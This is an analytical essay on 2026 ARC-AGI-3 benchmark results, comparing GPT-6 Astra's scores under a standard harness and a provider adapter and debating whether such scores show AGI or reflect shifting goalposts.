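Scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed very low for months. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Then on September 3, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" from OpenAI.

With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, so it loses its hidden reasoning after each request and has to start again from those notes. The adapter also preserves that reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

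The lost reasoning accounts for much of the gap. Under the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored 98.4% and 98.6% at the same settings, and 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). A model that keeps its earlier work apparently gains little from more reasoning effort at each step.

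Constantin's headline goes too far, though. With the same standard harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, so GPT-6 Astra was much better even without the adapter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores. If the 7.8% also tripled, Sol would still have scored only about 23%.

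Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that the right score depends on what we want to measure. For the engineering purpose of ranking models, the standard harness is better because it gives every model the same conditions. The philosophical question is whether any machine can learn these games as people do, and one success under fair conditions is enough to answer it. The adapter allows a fairer comparison with people because it carries the model's reasoning forward between moves, as people do with their own, but ARC Prize can't inspect that reasoning.

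By December the same games were close to saturated with one harness and still useful with the other. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports these results from ARC Prize's annual announcement:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness separates the three models by more than 30 points, but with the adapter, the two models that have scores are 2.5 points apart.

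### What did the high scores prove?

Chollet took the September result as evidence about the pace of progress. He said it was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). He had expected ARC-AGI-3 to last "about one year", or less if big developers targeted it directly, in a February post quoted in a forum thread with the commenter intenex. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% a little over five months after the benchmark launched.

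ARC Prize didn't call the model AGI. Digital Matters quotes it as saying that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and Dreamina's *Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?* (2026) attributes this to the limited set of environments the test covers.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). A concept this vague can't support a linking premise, because nobody can say what a machine would have to lack to fall short of AGI.

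Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, considered the result impressive but not proof of AGI, despite the test's name. ARC Prize had found that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and used them to plan. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit world models like these, felt vindicated. He thought the key question was how robust this ability would be, and expected the model to struggle with open-ended tasks outside the games.

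Chollet's own definition gives another reason for caution. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Digital Matters traces this figure to the adapter run. The result shows that the model learned efficiently within each game, but it doesn't account for what the model learned beforehand, which belongs in the P and E of Chollet's ratio. People also bring years of experience to a new game, and nobody has a good way to compare that experience with the model's training.

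The contest entries show how much of the work engineers can do for a machine. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system, built on an open model, that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 in the public rankings. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent is designed to test its guesses with short batches of moves and to keep files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The agent still has to discover the rules of each game, but engineers supplied the method for doing so. Frieder credits the scores to many such design choices together, none of them decisive alone.

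A much smaller system raises a more direct doubt about what the grid puzzles require. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 ranking, compared with the winning 2025 score of 24.03% on a different set of puzzles. Like Deep Blue, a small model built for one kind of puzzle can do surprisingly well without general intelligence. This result doesn't show that such a model could reach 95%, so it weakens the case for treating a middling score as a sign of intelligence more than the case for treating a near-perfect score as one.

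### Moving the goalposts

Each time a machine passes one of these tests, some people conclude that the test was never a good one. Critics call this moving the goalposts. The AI effect is the related tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet.

The best case for accusing skeptics of moving the goalposts starts with their past claims. They said that playing chess required general intelligence and that working out what a pronoun refers to required common sense. Each time a machine passed, they chose to drop the premise rather than accept the conclusion. If no performance could convince them that a machine had the ability being tested, they weren't really testing for it, because only a failure could count. They also rarely apply their new standards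 to people. Someone who dismisses a model's answer because the model learned it from other people's writing would have to dismiss much of their own knowledge too. Moving the goalposts also has practical risks, because a machine that can find flaws in software is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it intelligent.

Defenders of revision can say that learning from evidence often means giving up a premise. A doctor who finds that a blood marker for heart damage also rises in healthy people after a marathon doesn't have to diagnose every runner with heart disease. People similarly learned from Deep Blue that fast search can replace whatever Kasparov was doing when he played chess. The example of Ben shows that someone who had strong reasons to doubt that a machine could think should lose confidence in the test when the machine passes. A long run of revised tests may only mean that people are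 bad at guessing which tasks need general intelligence.

Ben can reasonably blame the test only up to a point. He initially gave the machine a 1% chance of being able to think, and its pass should have raised that to about 8%. If he still says 1%, he is ignoring evidence. If a second machine, which he also gave a 1% chance, passes a new test whose premise he trusts just as much, he can't blame that test too without asking why he keeps trusting premises that fail. At some point he should either stop proposing such tests or take the machines' successes more seriously.

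A revision is therefore more credible when the reviser can name something specific that the machine can't do or does differently, and explain why it matters. This was easy with Deep Blue. The Winograd researchers had a weaker but reasonable case, because the successful model had been trained on thousands of similar questions. Saying only that the machine doesn't "really" understand, without explaining what real understanding would change, would be evasive.

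Searle and Block published their objections in 1980 and 1981, so people who still hold those views haven't changed their standards in response to language models. But a language model doesn't look up stored conversations as Block's machine does, so anyone who uses his example against a language model must also argue that the way the model produces answers disqualifies it.

People can protect themselves against the charge of changing their standards later by saying in advance what would change their minds. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage did this at the end of 2024, when they bet on whether AI could do ten tasks. Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them, and that he wanted to see GPT-6 Astra try. People who disagree about the future of AI are less likely to argue afterwards about whether the tasks were fair if they agreed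 on them beforehand.

People can also loosen a definition to declare success, which is the same fault as tightening it to deny success. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once gave AGI a contractual meaning, but Brockman said that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term.

ARC Prize has handled this fairly well. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version of its test, Chollet said that passing it didn't amount to AGI. He said AGI would have arrived when nobody could still create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A year later, ARC Prize (2025) still held that AGI needed new ideas. In September 2026, it refused to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, following a rule it had already announced. Chollet also changed his forecast.

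A weakness of the rule is that failing to find such tasks may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to measure an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. The test will keep to Chollet's standard only if ordinary people can do these tasks, since a machine could fail a test that only unusually inventive people can pass and still match most people.
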